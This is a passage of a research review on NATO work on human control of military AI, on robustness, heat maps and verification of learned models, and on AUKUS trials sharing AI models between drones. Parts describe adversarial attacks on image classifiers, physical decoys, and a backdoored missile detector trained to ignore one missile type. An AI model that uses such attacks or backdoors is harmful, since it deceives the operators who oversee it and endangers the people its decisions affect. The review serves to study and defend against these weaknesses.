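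Testing would also have to cover the whole formation. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can control each system separately and still lose control when many interact. The published experiments involve individuals at screens, simulated groups or a single submarine team. In a more relevant trial, researchers would give several vehicle crews a realistic number of drones, jam their links, remove one crew without warning, and record which machines nobody is controlling and for how long.

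## NATO studies of human control and human-autonomy teaming

The Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel of the NATO STO has run a series of joint studies on how people work with autonomous systems and stay in control of them. The early studies dealt with human-autonomy teaming, NATO's name for human-machine teaming, and the later ones with meaningful human control. The main result so far is the HFM-330 task group's December 2025 report, which describes 17 possible methods for keeping people in control but offers no universal solution.

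### From teaming to control

The HFM-247 task group studied human-autonomy teaming. *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, a contribution from NASA researchers, describes a ground station with a program that recommends where to divert an airliner. The researchers added features based on three ideas: information should flow both ways between person and program, the program should show its reasoning, and the operator should direct how the two work together. For example, a dispatcher might tell the program that a sick passenger's need for a hospital outweighs the cost of fuel, and the program would rank the airports again. Participants worked with and without these features, and the results suggested both advantages and disadvantages.

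The HFM-300 symposium in 2018 opened the subject to a wider group of researchers. By then the panel was shifting its attention towards human control. An exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, brought together research organisations from the United States, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany and Sweden, and drew up the six conditions for human control that Dstl later used. The HFM-322 workshop followed, and its report appeared in June 2023.

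HFM-330 did the longest study. Boardman and McNeish, who drew on it for Dstl, say the work took four years and list Kate Devitt of Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems centre among the group's members. NATO released the report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The exploratory team was at work by October 2019, more than six years earlier, and generative AI went from a research topic to an everyday tool in the meantime.

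### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign for limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, where states discuss these weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons. The campaign group Article 36 made the phrase popular, and its first papers on the subject date from 2013. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a legal analysis by Kwik, lists two of them, one of which criticised British policy and called for human control over individual attacks.

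Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea of meaningful human control in a briefing for the April 2016 UN meeting. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, still cites the briefing. Roff and Moyes started from the premises that a machine should not use force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them is not really in control. The word "meaningful" excludes that kind of button-pressing. Article 36 also said that control requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user, time to act, and someone who is accountable.

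Governments could support the phrase without agreeing on what it required. Many preferred other terms. Boardman and McNeish give a long list of these, in which "appropriate", "sufficient" or "substantive" can be paired with "control", "judgment", "involvement" or "supervision". Britain's term is "context-appropriate human involvement".

### Three readings

The strictest reading of meaningful human control requires a person to decide on each attack. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue for involving a person because a person can stop a malfunctioning weapon, can answer for the result and, unlike a machine, is a moral agent. They would make this control the default and allow less only for agreed exceptions, such as defences against incoming munitions.

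Van Diggelen works at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and has chaired several of the NATO groups. *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control over AI-based systems* (van Diggelen, 2019) presents the call for a ban alongside the opposing view that battles move too fast for human involvement and that machines with artificial ethics could make war more humane. Both positions assume that control means a person acting at the moment of attack. Since people often accept wrong advice from a machine, approving each attack may also protect less than it seems to.

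Under a second reading, people can exercise control by setting limits in advance. In a study with the International Committee of the Red Cross, SIPRI (2020) examined the legal, ethical and operational reasons for control and recommended combining three kinds of measure. Users can limit a weapon's targets, area and running time. They can control its surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene. Boardman and McNeish add that control in advance is meaningful only if the planners have considered the moral and legal problems that might come up.

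On the third reading, control is a property of the whole system over its life, from policy and design to training and use. A diagram Britain submitted to the UN talks in 2020 shows points throughout a weapon's life at which people can influence it. Boardman and McNeish cite the philosopher Steven Umbrello's argument that control over design is stricter than control during use, because an operator who can intervene may not understand why the system is behaving as it is. The drawback is that influence may be divided among so many people that none of them has enough.

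The readings differ in a hypothetical case where a commander launches a drone to destroy any air defence radar it finds within a 10-kilometre square over the next hour. On the strictest reading, the commander lacks control because nobody approved the particular radar. On the second, the launch may be acceptable if the square contains no civilians and the drone attacks only radars. The third also requires evidence about how engineers tested the drone and what the commander knew about its faults.

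The first two readings nearly agree if the launch counts as one attack, because the commander approved it, but they differ widely if the strike on each radar counts as a separate attack. A government could therefore accept "control over individual attacks" and still allow the drone by defining an attack broadly.

### What HFM-330 means by control

HFM-330 uses the third reading. According to Boardman and McNeish, its working description is that people can make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, so as to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, either immediately or in the future.

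The description leaves out accountability, which Article 36 had included. An operator could meet it fully even if no one had settled who answers for a mistake. An earlier Dstl paper had separated "meaningful" control, which serves law and ethics, from "effective" control, which serves military performance. The description covers both aims, which can conflict. For example, a second check on each target may protect civilians but delay a shot at an incoming missile.

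NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025) classifies control by when people exercise it, who exercises it, and whether it is direct or indirect. The report's first scenario involves an armed ground robot in a tunnel. The details in the table are hypothetical.

| | One form of control | The other form |
|---|---|---|
| When | In real time: an operator watches the video and can stop the robot | Beforehand: a commander forbids it to fire beyond a certain junction |
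| By whom | One person: the operator drives it and decides when it fires | Several people: the commander sets the limits, the operator drives, and an engineer maintains the recognition software |
| How | Direct: the operator orders it to hold fire | Indirect: trainers change the images from which it learns |

Radio works badly underground, so an operator may lose real-time control of an armed robot when it turns a corner. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the robot does if that happens. Holding fire would prevent it from shooting a civilian by mistake, but also from protecting the soldiers following it.

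The kind of AI also affects which controls work. NATO's report distinguishes older planning and search programs from deep learning and generative AI. An engineer can inspect the rule that keeps a planning program out of a side tunnel. If the engineer gives a generative model that limit in a written instruction, the model may misinterpret it, so the engineer would want a separate barrier that the model cannot override.

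### The 17 methods

The methods range from design guidelines to metrics for situational awareness and training for organisations, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next. A scenario in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop* (2024), also from TNO, can show how each kind of method would work. In it, automatic guns protect a military base against light vehicles carrying explosives. When the risk of an attack is high, a guard can order the guns to fire at vehicles identified as hostile within a marked zone. The dangers are that the guns hit bystanders or that someone misidentifies a vehicle.

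HFM-330 drafted the requirements that Boardman and McNeish published, including the one for sufficient time. If the guns' zone extends 300 metres from the fence, a vehicle approaching at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) crosses it in 20 seconds. If the software takes 3 seconds to identify the vehicle and the guns take 4 seconds to aim and stop it, 13 of the 20 seconds are left for the guard.

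Testers can then put guards in a simulator. If the slowest takes 11 seconds, the design passes at this speed. But a vehicle travelling at 25 metres a second arrives in 12 seconds, which leaves only 5 for the guard. Restoring the full 11 seconds would require a zone of 450 metres:

25 × (3 + 11 + 4) = 450

The commander may be unable to clear that much land. The alternatives are to slow traffic with concrete barriers, speed up the software, or accept that the guard has no real control over fast vehicles.

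The testers also need enough trials. If none of 60 decisions is late, then by the rule of three the testers can claim only that no more than about one in 20 will be late.

**Metrics for situational awareness.** Since the 1980s, aviation researchers have commonly measured situational awareness by pausing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking participants what is happening. Researchers might ask the guard how many vehicles are in the zone, which ones the software has marked as hostile and what the guns will do next, then compare the answers with the record. A guard who knows where the vehicles are but cannot predict what the guns will do needs better displays or training on the guns.

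A high score does not prove control, because a guard could answer every question correctly and still have no means of stopping the guns. The pause also interrupts the task, so researchers need other measures in live exercises.

**Training for organisations.** The officers at the base who write the guards' orders and set their shift lengths would also need to learn the guns' limits. An exercise could test whether a guard who reports that the guns did not respond to a command gets an answer before the next shift.

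### The bowtie model

The "holistic bowtie" diagram relates the methods to each other. It connects individuals and human-machine systems with organisations and societies, and extends as far as Earth and space, according to GovConExec. It is meant to show how action at one level affects control at another.

*A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop* gives examples of what can go wrong with the guns at different levels, including faulty moving parts, badly allocated responsibilities and discrimination against particular groups. The table places these examples on the bowtie and adds a possible check at each level.

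| Level | Problem | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The guard has too little time to judge a fast vehicle | Time decisions in a simulator |
| Human-machine system | A motor sticks and a gun keeps turning after an order to stop | Test the stop command with deliberate faults |
| Organisation | The guard and the duty officer each think the other is responsible for declaring a high risk | Run an unannounced exercise and record who acts |
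| Society | The software wrongly marks one community's vehicles more often than others | Compare false alarm rates between groups |

Suppose local farmers drive pickup trucks similar to those used in past attacks. The software wrongly marks 12 of their 400 trips as hostile (3 per cent), and 15 of 3,000 trips by other harmless drivers (0.5 per cent). The farmers' trips are six times as likely to be wrongly marked, but the average false alarm rate across both groups, which is below 1 per cent, would not show this.

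A change outside the fence can weaken the guard's control without any fault in the guns. If a market opens on the road and the farmers' traffic triples, the guard has three times as many false alarms from pickups to judge, sometimes two at once, and 13 seconds is no longer enough. Retraining the software might take months. The quickest remedy may be for the commander to move the checkpoint or agree on a different route with the farmers, which an engineer who looked only at the software would probably miss.

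In this example, the bowtie helps by making people look for causes and remedies beyond the machine. It does not show how much a weakness at one level matters or whether strength at another makes up for it. Good relations with the farmers, for instance, do not help a guard who has 5 seconds to decide. Including Earth and space makes the diagram more complete, but it's hard to see how a gun designer would use those levels.

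### Team design patterns

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines divide work. It usually includes a simple drawing of who does what, along with the conditions the arrangement needs and its known advantages and disadvantages. Designers can compare patterns before anyone writes software.

In a 2019 talk, van Diggelen gives the example of a warship's crew who notice small craft approaching. Some are probably fishing boats, others may be fast attack boats, and there may be a drone overhead. The crew have little time and too much information, and the enemy may be trying to deceive them. A designer might compare three patterns.

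| Pattern | On the ship | Suits | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Software ranks the craft by threat, and an officer decides about each | A few craft, with minutes to spare | An overloaded officer accepts the ranking unread |
| Divided tasks | Software deals with drones, and the officer deals with boats | Craft that the software can tell apart reliably | Nobody looks at a boat that the software has taken for a drone |
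| Action unless stopped | Software acts after a countdown unless the officer objects | Threats that are unmistakable, such as an incoming missile | The officer is distracted, and silence counts as consent |

The ship could start with advice and switch to the countdown when the craft exceed a set number. Someone in an office would have to choose that number months earlier, and the choice would determine how much control the officer has. An enemy who learned the number could send enough empty boats to trigger the countdown.

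van Diggelen and three colleagues later proposed methods for analysing, designing and evaluating control in military teams. They treat control as something that several people exercise over a long period, partly in advance and partly in real time. Their case study applies some of the methods to an imagined team of soldiers and robots on a search-and-rescue task. It shows what the methods produce on paper, but cannot show whether real soldiers would have more control as a result.

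To measure that, researchers could first ask officers, with plenty of time, how they would want the ship to treat each of 50 approaching craft. The officers would later face the same craft in a simulator, under pressure, using one of the three patterns. The proportion of cases in which the ship did what the officer had wanted would be a reasonable measure of control. This differs from accuracy because an officer can be wrong about a boat and still get the outcome they chose. NASA's experiment made a similar comparison by switching teaming features on and off, but it involved airline dispatch.

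### Information warfare

The HFM-377 symposium, held in Amsterdam in October 2024, considered human control in information warfare. Approving each action is even less practical there than with weapons. Software that looks for coordinated false messages may classify thousands of posts an hour, while a person spending 10 seconds on each could check only 360. Removing a genuine post does small but real harm. Instead of approving every removal, people could set rules for what the software may remove by itself and check a sample of its decisions.

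Kosack and Krüger, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare*, discussed how people and AI could work together to resist information operations. *Team Metrics* (2024) proposed monitoring the performance of a team of people who control several drones, to make sure that the team is efficient and oversees the drones adequately. Measuring the whole team matters because a drone can go unwatched even when every member is busy.

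In its summary of the symposium, NATO warned that human factors could again be the first thing sacrificed for speed, and called for robust ways to evaluate meaningful human control. By then, HFM-330 had been working on the subject for about four years.

### Can anyone check it?

Critics of meaningful human control, including Kwik and several governments, object that it is too ambiguous to serve as law or policy. HFM-330's approach is open to a stronger form of this objection, because if control belongs to the whole system over its whole life, almost any weapon is under some human control. A manufacturer could cite design reviews, training and rules of engagement as evidence of control, and a lawyer reviewing the weapon under Article 36 would have no obvious ground for calling them insufficient.

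The group concludes that control is not a simple attribute of a machine and that no single solution fits every use. This is right but incomplete. A rule that a person must press a button is easy to check, but the guard who has only 5 seconds to judge a truck would satisfy it. A single pass mark could also falsely reassure people after the system moves. Boardman and McNeish point out that control must be reassessed when conditions change, which will be difficult during an operation.

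Tests can still show that a guard lacks control, even though no test proves that a guard has it. If the guard cannot decide in time, cannot stop the guns or cannot predict what they will do, the guard does not have real-time control, however good the training and policy are. The developer would then have to show that limits set in advance are sufficient or keep the guns out of service. HFM-330's six conditions could serve as such tests if each project had to set minimum values and an independent reviewer had to approve them. In the draft requirements, the project sets the values, so a hurried project could define "sufficient time" as whatever time its guards get.

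Kwik's analysis gives lawyers a better starting point. It breaks control into five elements: awareness of the weapon and its surroundings, the choice of weapon and settings, control over the context of use, prediction of the effects, and accountability. A reviewer can ask for evidence of each. Adding accountability would fill the gap in HFM-330's working description.

The evidence for the 17 methods is uneven. Measures of situational awareness have the best support, since researchers have used them with pilots and other operators for decades, though mostly to improve performance. Timed trials and other user tests are also well established. Training people and designing around their needs are sensible for the same reasons as in any dangerous job, but those reasons do not show how much either adds to control over a learning machine. The bowtie organises ideas and makes no testable predictions.

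NATO presents the methods as candidates, and the group hopes they will lead to research on practical solutions, according to Nordic Defence Sector. A useful next study would apply several methods, separately and together, to one system, such as the base's guns, and measure how often guards prevent a wrong shot. Member nations already have the guards and simulators needed for such a study, and many also have the guns.

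## NATO research on explaining, hardening and verifying machine learning

Several groups in the NATO STO have studied how to explain what a learned model does, protect it against manipulation and prove properties of its behaviour. Most of this work belongs to the Information Systems Technology (IST) and Sensors and Electronics Technology (SET) panels. Their public findings are more about gaps in knowledge than how well particular defences work. NATO planned a certification standard for responsible AI by the end of 2023, but there was no public sign of a finished standard by late 2026.

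### From IST-144 to IST-169

The main line of work began with IST-144, a task group on searching text, images and video together. According to Granak and colleagues, the Dutch and Norwegian teams demonstrated image search, the British team extracted names and relationships from documents, and the American team picked out social media users likely to belong to a terrorist group.

The group found high false alarm rates on large data sets. The drone's flags for military lorries have the same problem, which gets worse as targets become rarer. If only 100 of a million accounts belong to members of a terrorist group, and software classifies both members and non-members correctly 99 per cent of the time, only about one in 100 of the accounts it flags will belong to a member.

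IST-144 concluded that armed forces must be able to prove a system's robustness and accountability before they can trust it. IST-169, the group on robustness and accountability in machine learning, was set up for this reason and was still active in August 2022. Its aims are better documented than its results. *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* (de Marchi, Sharp and colleagues, 2021) sets out two problems for the group.

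One problem is that a customer may be unable to find a backdoor in a model. The group's example is a missile detector trained to ignore one specific type of missile. The model may be too large and complex for anyone to find the backdoor by inspection, and it would make sense for an enemy to choose a new type of missile, so that the buyer has no recordings of it to test with. The group therefore planned to study what documentation a customer should demand about a model's training.

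The other problem is how to show, after something has gone wrong, that a decision was correct given the information available at the time. Most models give an answer that the user can only accept or reject. De Marchi and colleagues expect models to need major changes to provide a record that can show this, especially if they continue to learn in service. For the vehicle-labelling drone, an investigator would need at least the original image, the label and the exact version of the model. If the unit had since retrained the model and kept only the new version, nobody could reproduce the decision.

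Other groups worked on particular uses of machine learning. SET-283 dealt with recognising targets in radar images. IST-163 compared civilian and military techniques that use deep learning to defend computer networks, according to the Royal Military Academy's *STO-TR-IST-163 Deep Machine Learning for Cyber Defense*.

### Changed conditions and manipulated inputs

*Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) defines robustness as stable performance across varied and unexpected conditions. It distinguishes adversarial causes of failure, such as a pattern that an enemy paints on a lorry to confuse the software, from non-adversarial ones, such as snow on a bus.

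Testers can measure robustness to changed conditions by comparing accuracy in each one, but only for the conditions that somebody thought to include.

Manipulated inputs require a different measure because an attacker looks for the worst case. Testers first set a limit on the change, such as how much the brightness of each pixel may vary. They then count an image as correct only if the model still labels it correctly after an attack within that limit. Testers cannot try every permitted change, so they use a program that searches for damaging ones. A better search may find more errors, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true accuracy.

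Madry, Makelov and colleagues ran a well-known civilian experiment of this kind, reported in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They used CIFAR-10, a public set of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cars, lorries and aeroplanes. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would barely notice. They hardened a second model by training it to label attacked images correctly.

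| Test | Ordinary model, per cent correct | Hardened model, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 95.2 | 87.3 |
| Attacked photographs | 3.5 | 50.0 |

Hardening helped a great deal, but it lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs by about eight percentage points, and half of the attacks still succeeded. A longer search reduced the hardened model's score to 45.8 per cent. Another model, trained only against a quick, one-step attack, got 95.1 per cent right under that attack but nothing right under the stronger one. A supplier who reports accuracy "under attack" therefore has to say which attack was used.

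These tests assume that the attacker knows the model and can alter the digital image. An enemy might learn the model by capturing a drone and copying its software, but would usually have to deceive the drone's camera with paint, netting or decoys. These physical changes are cruder than pixel changes but can be much larger, so a model that resists tiny digital changes may still misclassify a lorry under a net as a shed.

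De Marchi and colleagues also want the input from military sensors to be unpredictable enough that an enemy cannot easily feed the system false data. For example, a drone could take a second look at a suspicious vehicle from a random angle. A decoy that works from the expected direction might fail from the side, although the second look would take time and could expose the drone.

### Recognising vehicles in radar images

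Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes from a moving aircraft or satellite into an image. The radar works at night and through cloud, but its images look little like photographs. A small change in viewing angle can greatly change how a vehicle looks. Much of the public research uses MSTAR, a 1990s American collection of radar images of military vehicles.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, tested a neural network on ten types of vehicle from MSTAR. They trained it on 2,747 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal, and it correctly classified about 99 per cent of 2,425 images taken at 15 degrees. In a harder test with four types of vehicle, they trained the network on images taken at 17 degrees, and it correctly classified about 96 per cent of images taken at 30 degrees.

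These high scores may not show that such networks recognise vehicles. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* reports that some methods classified MSTAR images well even when the targets were hidden. With ten equally common types of vehicle, a program given only the background should be right about 10 per cent of the time. A much higher score means that the program can identify the type from the background, perhaps because the radar always recorded each type in the same place. This would not help in service, where an enemy's tank will be on different ground.

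As an alternative, the researchers behind that data set put model military vehicles on a turntable and recorded the radar echoes from many angles. The controlled setting gives a network fewer background clues to learn from, but it also lacks the trees, mud and camouflage that make real vehicles hard to recognise. The collection is therefore more useful for comparing methods fairly than for predicting how well they will work in war.

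Any buyer could repeat the hidden-target test cheaply. If the drone's software still reports lorries after someone erases every lorry from the pictures, the developer needs better training data, even if the original score was high.

### What a heat map shows

A heat map is a coloured layer over an image that marks the areas with the most influence on a model's answer. One way to make it is to cover each part of the image in turn and measure how far the model's score for that answer falls. Suppose a drone's software gives a vehicle a score of 0.90 for "lorry". Covering the cab lowers the score to 0.40, while covering a patch of road lowers it only to 0.88. The map would show the cab in a strong colour and the road in a weak one.

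Such a map can expose the MSTAR problem. If the ground around the tank is bright and the tank is dark, the network has probably learned to recognise the ground instead of the tank. An analyst could see this without knowing how the network works.

A reassuring map is harder to interpret. It shows where the important pixels are but not what the network detected there. A bright patch on a lorry's roof might mean that the network has recognised the roof, or that it associates the snow on it with military lorries. The method can also miss evidence that appears twice. If an ambulance has two red crosses and either is enough for the network to recognise it, covering one at a time barely changes the score, so neither cross appears important on the map.

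Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned values in image-recognition networks with random ones, which destroyed the networks' ability to recognise anything. Several mapping methods then produced very different maps, as they should. Others produced nearly the same map as before, apparently because they mostly traced the edges of objects. An analyst using one of these methods could take a neat outline of a lorry as proof that the network has learned to recognise lorries, when a network with random values would have produced nearly the same outline.

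Heat maps are therefore better suited to developers looking for faults than to operators deciding whether to believe a label. Before giving maps to operators, a project should repeat the randomising test on its own software and measure whether people with the maps reject more wrong labels than people without them.

### Proving that a label stays the same

Unlike testing, which tries only a few of the possible inputs, mathematical verification covers all of them within a stated limit. It can therefore show that no permitted change to an image will alter the network's label.

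Suppose a tiny network looks at two brightness values, *x* for the front of a vehicle and *y* for the back. Each lies between 0 and 1. The network calculates two intermediate values and replaces either with zero if it is negative:

*a* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 0.5)

*b* = max(0, *x* − *y*)

The final score is *a* − *b*, and a positive score means "lorry". For an image with *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.4, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.2. The score is 0.3, so the label is "lorry".

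If both brightness values can change by up to 0.1, *x* can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and *y* from 0.3 to 0.5. A quick method finds the range of each intermediate value separately. The smallest possible *a* is 0.3 and the largest possible *b* is 0.4, so the method can only guarantee a score of at least −0.1, which is not enough to prove that the label stays the same.

The quick method is too pessimistic because *a* is smallest when *x* is low and *b* is largest when *x* is high, which cannot happen at once. An exact method keeps track of this. Neither intermediate value needs replacing with zero in this range, so the score is:

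(*x* + *y* − 0.5) − (*x* − *y*) = 2*y* − 0.5

The lowest *y* is 0.3, so the lowest score is 0.1. This proves that the label is always "lorry".

| Permitted change | Lowest score, quick method | Lowest score, exact method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Both methods prove that the label stays the same |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Only the exact method proves it |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | The label can change, for example at *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.2 |

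The exact method scales poorly because each intermediate unit can be in one of two states, depending on whether the network replaces its value with zero, so each added unit can double the number of combinations to check. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of experimental networks for preventing collisions between uncrewed aircraft. Each network had only five inputs and 300 units, but that allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Their program avoided checking most of them by ruling out whole groups at a time. Image-recognition networks can have millions of units. The quick method handles larger networks, but its estimates tend to become more pessimistic with each layer until it can no longer prove anything useful.

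The proof also shows only that the network's label stays the same under small, specified changes to the image. If the network has mistaken an ambulance for a lorry, the proof guarantees that it will repeat the mistake under those changes. A proof limited to changes in brightness does not cover a vehicle seen from another side or half hidden by a tree. Verification is most useful for small networks with a few well-understood inputs, such as those for avoiding collisions, where engineers can specify the correct output.

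An STO exploratory team in 2012 considered verification and validation one of the main obstacles to adopting autonomous systems, according to Granak and colleagues. A later STO specialists' meeting on military decision-making found that code had become too large and complex for any formal analysis. In 2022, Granak and colleagues still described verification and validation as the biggest challenge for uncrewed vehicles, and found little research on adapting the procedures to military needs. The American agency DARPA has funded programmes on the same problems.

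### Generative AI

The review by Granak and colleagues covers research from 2010 to 2021, before generative AI became widely used. The STO has since covered generative AI in HFM-330's study of human control. The methods for image networks do not transfer easily to generative models.

Testers can define a small change to an image by limiting how far each pixel changes, but text has no equally good measure. Replacing "hold fire" with "open fire" changes only one word but reverses the order. A complete rewrite can also leave the meaning the same. A proof that a model gives the same answer for every sentence within two words of the original would therefore cover some sentences that should get a different answer.

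Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so one correct summary of an intelligence report is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Testers need to repeat each question and count how often the model leaves out something vital. Asking the model to explain its answer does not solve this, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached the answer. Recording the model's sources so that an analyst can check them would do more for accountability.

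### Why nations find this research hard to share

Developers rarely have large sets of labelled military data, according to Granak and colleagues, who also found too little research on how much labelled data a given task needs. The best images of an enemy's vehicles are usually secret because they reveal what a nation's sensors can see. Sharing only the trained model is also risky, since someone may be able to recover part of the training data from it. Public collections such as MSTAR are the obvious substitute, so a flaw in one can affect research in many countries.

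Simulated data can fill some gaps but may be misleading. In one STO workshop, researchers used machine learning to create opponents for simulated air combat. They had no good data on how a real opponent behaves, and recognised that students might learn to beat opponents that act unlike real ones.

IST-144 partly avoided the problem by having each nation demonstrate its own software on a common scenario. Nations could extend this by agreeing on a test procedure, each running it on its own secret data and exchanging only the results. But scores of 90 per cent in one country and 80 per cent in another would be hard to compare if the second country had chosen more difficult images. The nations would need at least one small shared test set to calibrate the results.

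Slow publication is another obstacle. In 2019 a year-long exploratory team examined machine learning for radar, with Australia, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland among the countries invited, according to NATO's *Integrating Compressive Sensing and Machine Learning Techniques for Radar Applications*. The report of SET-288, a task group with nearly the same title, appeared in 2025. General findings, such as the need to test at new angles, can still be useful after such a delay, but a comparison of particular models will probably be out of date. The STO could publish test data and interim results each year and keep the long reports for conclusions that will last.

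### NATO's principles and the missing standard

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under the reliability principle, which is closest to the technical research, NATO requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within them throughout a system's life. Governability includes being able to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways.

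These aims are reasonable, but a tester cannot apply the principles without first deciding how accurate a vehicle detector must be in snow, which attacks it must withstand and what counts as an adequate explanation. A detector that is right 87 per cent of the time and resists half of all attacks could be more or less "reliable" than one that is right 95 per cent of the time and resists almost none, depending on how likely an attack is.

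NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to help put the principles into practice. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard, which was to include quality controls and help companies and institutions show that their projects comply with international law and NATO's values. The board planned to finish it by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The board's founding document requires NATO's own bodies to comply with the standard "once issued" but lets member nations choose whether to use its toolkits, so the standard would not automatically bind the national forces that own most of the weapons.

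In its revised AI strategy of 2024, NATO acknowledged that it needed a better understanding of the available testers, safety bodies and certification services, and that it and its members needed access to specialised laboratories and test sites. In August 2025 it published a data quality framework to complement the strategy (NATO, 2025). Better data should help developers, but the framework does not certify that a particular system is safe to use.

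In 2026 McDermid wrote that NATO had yet to develop an overarching standard for monitoring bias mitigation in military AI. MRU's *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements*, a Lithuanian project report from June 2026, covers the principles and approvals an AI system needs before NATO can use it, but names no certification standard for responsible AI. Neither source is conclusive, since a standard could exist without being public, but one meant to guide companies would be of little use if they could not read it.

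For now, NATO's established route is security accreditation, in which an authority certifies that a system meets NATO's security rules before it joins the Alliance's networks. The main rules are not public, but MRU describes requirements for encryption, access control and reporting incidents. These protect the software from intruders, but they would not reveal if the software was recognising tanks by the ground beneath them. Nor would they stop an enemy from fooling it with a painted decoy, which requires no access to the network.

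The research helps explain the delay. A robustness certificate needs agreed conditions, a named attack and a pass mark, but in 2022 Granak and colleagues found only limited efforts to develop common standards and metrics. NATO could start with a narrower step, such as a standard form on which developers report their test results, including the hidden-target test and accuracy under a specified attack. The form would let buyers compare systems and would show which tests predict failures in service, though it would not certify any system.

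The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation among European Union countries, has done some of this groundwork. Its 2025 paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, has one annex on risks, including attacks with manipulated inputs, and another that gives definitions and measures for individual properties. For example, the paper distinguishes repeatability, or how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions, from reproducibility, or whether someone who follows the same process with the same inputs gets the same or a similar model. These definitions are more specific than NATO's principles and could supply some of the vocabulary for a standard. Repeatability alone is a poor guide to safety, however, because a detector can repeat the same error every time, such as labelling snow-covered buses as military lorries.

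## AUKUS trials of shared AI on uncrewed vehicles

Since 2023 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have run trials in which they exchange AI models, retrain them in the field and fly them on one another's drones. A separate trial exposed robotic ground vehicles to jamming. The three governments report that the exchanges worked, but they have published almost nothing about how accurately the models recognised targets or how well the vehicles performed under attack.

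### The pact and the earlier exercises

The three countries announced AUKUS in September 2021. Its first part, Pillar I, is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI and autonomy, undersea warfare and quantum devices, according to Mondaq's *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*.

The partners had already worked on autonomy in the Technical Cooperation Program, a research partnership that also includes Canada and New Zealand. Its main autonomy project ended in November 2018 with an exercise at Jervis Bay, Australia, which tested Allied IMPACT, the control system that Gaetjens and colleagues later used in their ethics case study. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports figures of a kind not published for the AUKUS trials. Average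 "mission completeness" was above 92 per cent. Operators took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder and answered commanders' questions with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Their trust in the system varied.

These results are limited because only six of the 17 vehicles were real, there were just 13 trials, and the published figures include no comparison with an ordinary control room. However, readers can see what the researchers measured.

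American and British scientists then built a shared "toolbox" of AI models. In November 2022 they took it to a US Army experiment in California, where they retrained models on computers close to the vehicles, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. They also wrote model cards to help soldiers choose between the algorithms. The next month, the team retrained a model at a ground station on Salisbury Plain in England and updated it on British drones in flight.

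### Upavon, April 2023

The first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy, organised by Dstl, took place at Upavon, an airfield in Wiltshire, with more than 70 participants. Drones had to find and track military vehicles in real time and share what they found. The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) lists two types of drone, the British Blue Bear Ghost and the CT220, which Australia supplied. The ground vehicles were a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, an uncrewed Viking, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90, an armoured carrier from the former Eastern Bloc. The ministry does not say which were targets, though it presumably hired the Abbot as one.

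The teams developed recognition models together and ran them on one another's drones. When the mission changed, they retrained the models to recognise new targets and passed the new versions to their partners.

It is unclear where the retraining happened. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) refers to "live retraining at the edge of models in flight", which could mean that a drone's own computer did the training, or that a ground team trained a new version and sent it to the drone, as in December 2022. The difference matters for assurance because a ground team can test a new version before any drone uses it.

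Britain and Australia called the retraining and the exchange of models world firsts. The U.S. Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* calls them firsts "for the trilateral". That is more accurate for the retraining, because Britain and the United States had updated a model in flight four months earlier.

The teams tested target identification and applied "test and evaluation processes", but the governments did not describe those processes or release detection rates, false alarm rates or update times. Nor did they report whether the retrained models still recognised the old targets. The trial therefore shows that the partners could move a model between drones and replace it quickly, but not that the replacement was better. A model trained on one OT-90 on one plain might recognise only that vehicle in that place, so a proper test would use a different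 OT-90 somewhere else.

### TORVICE

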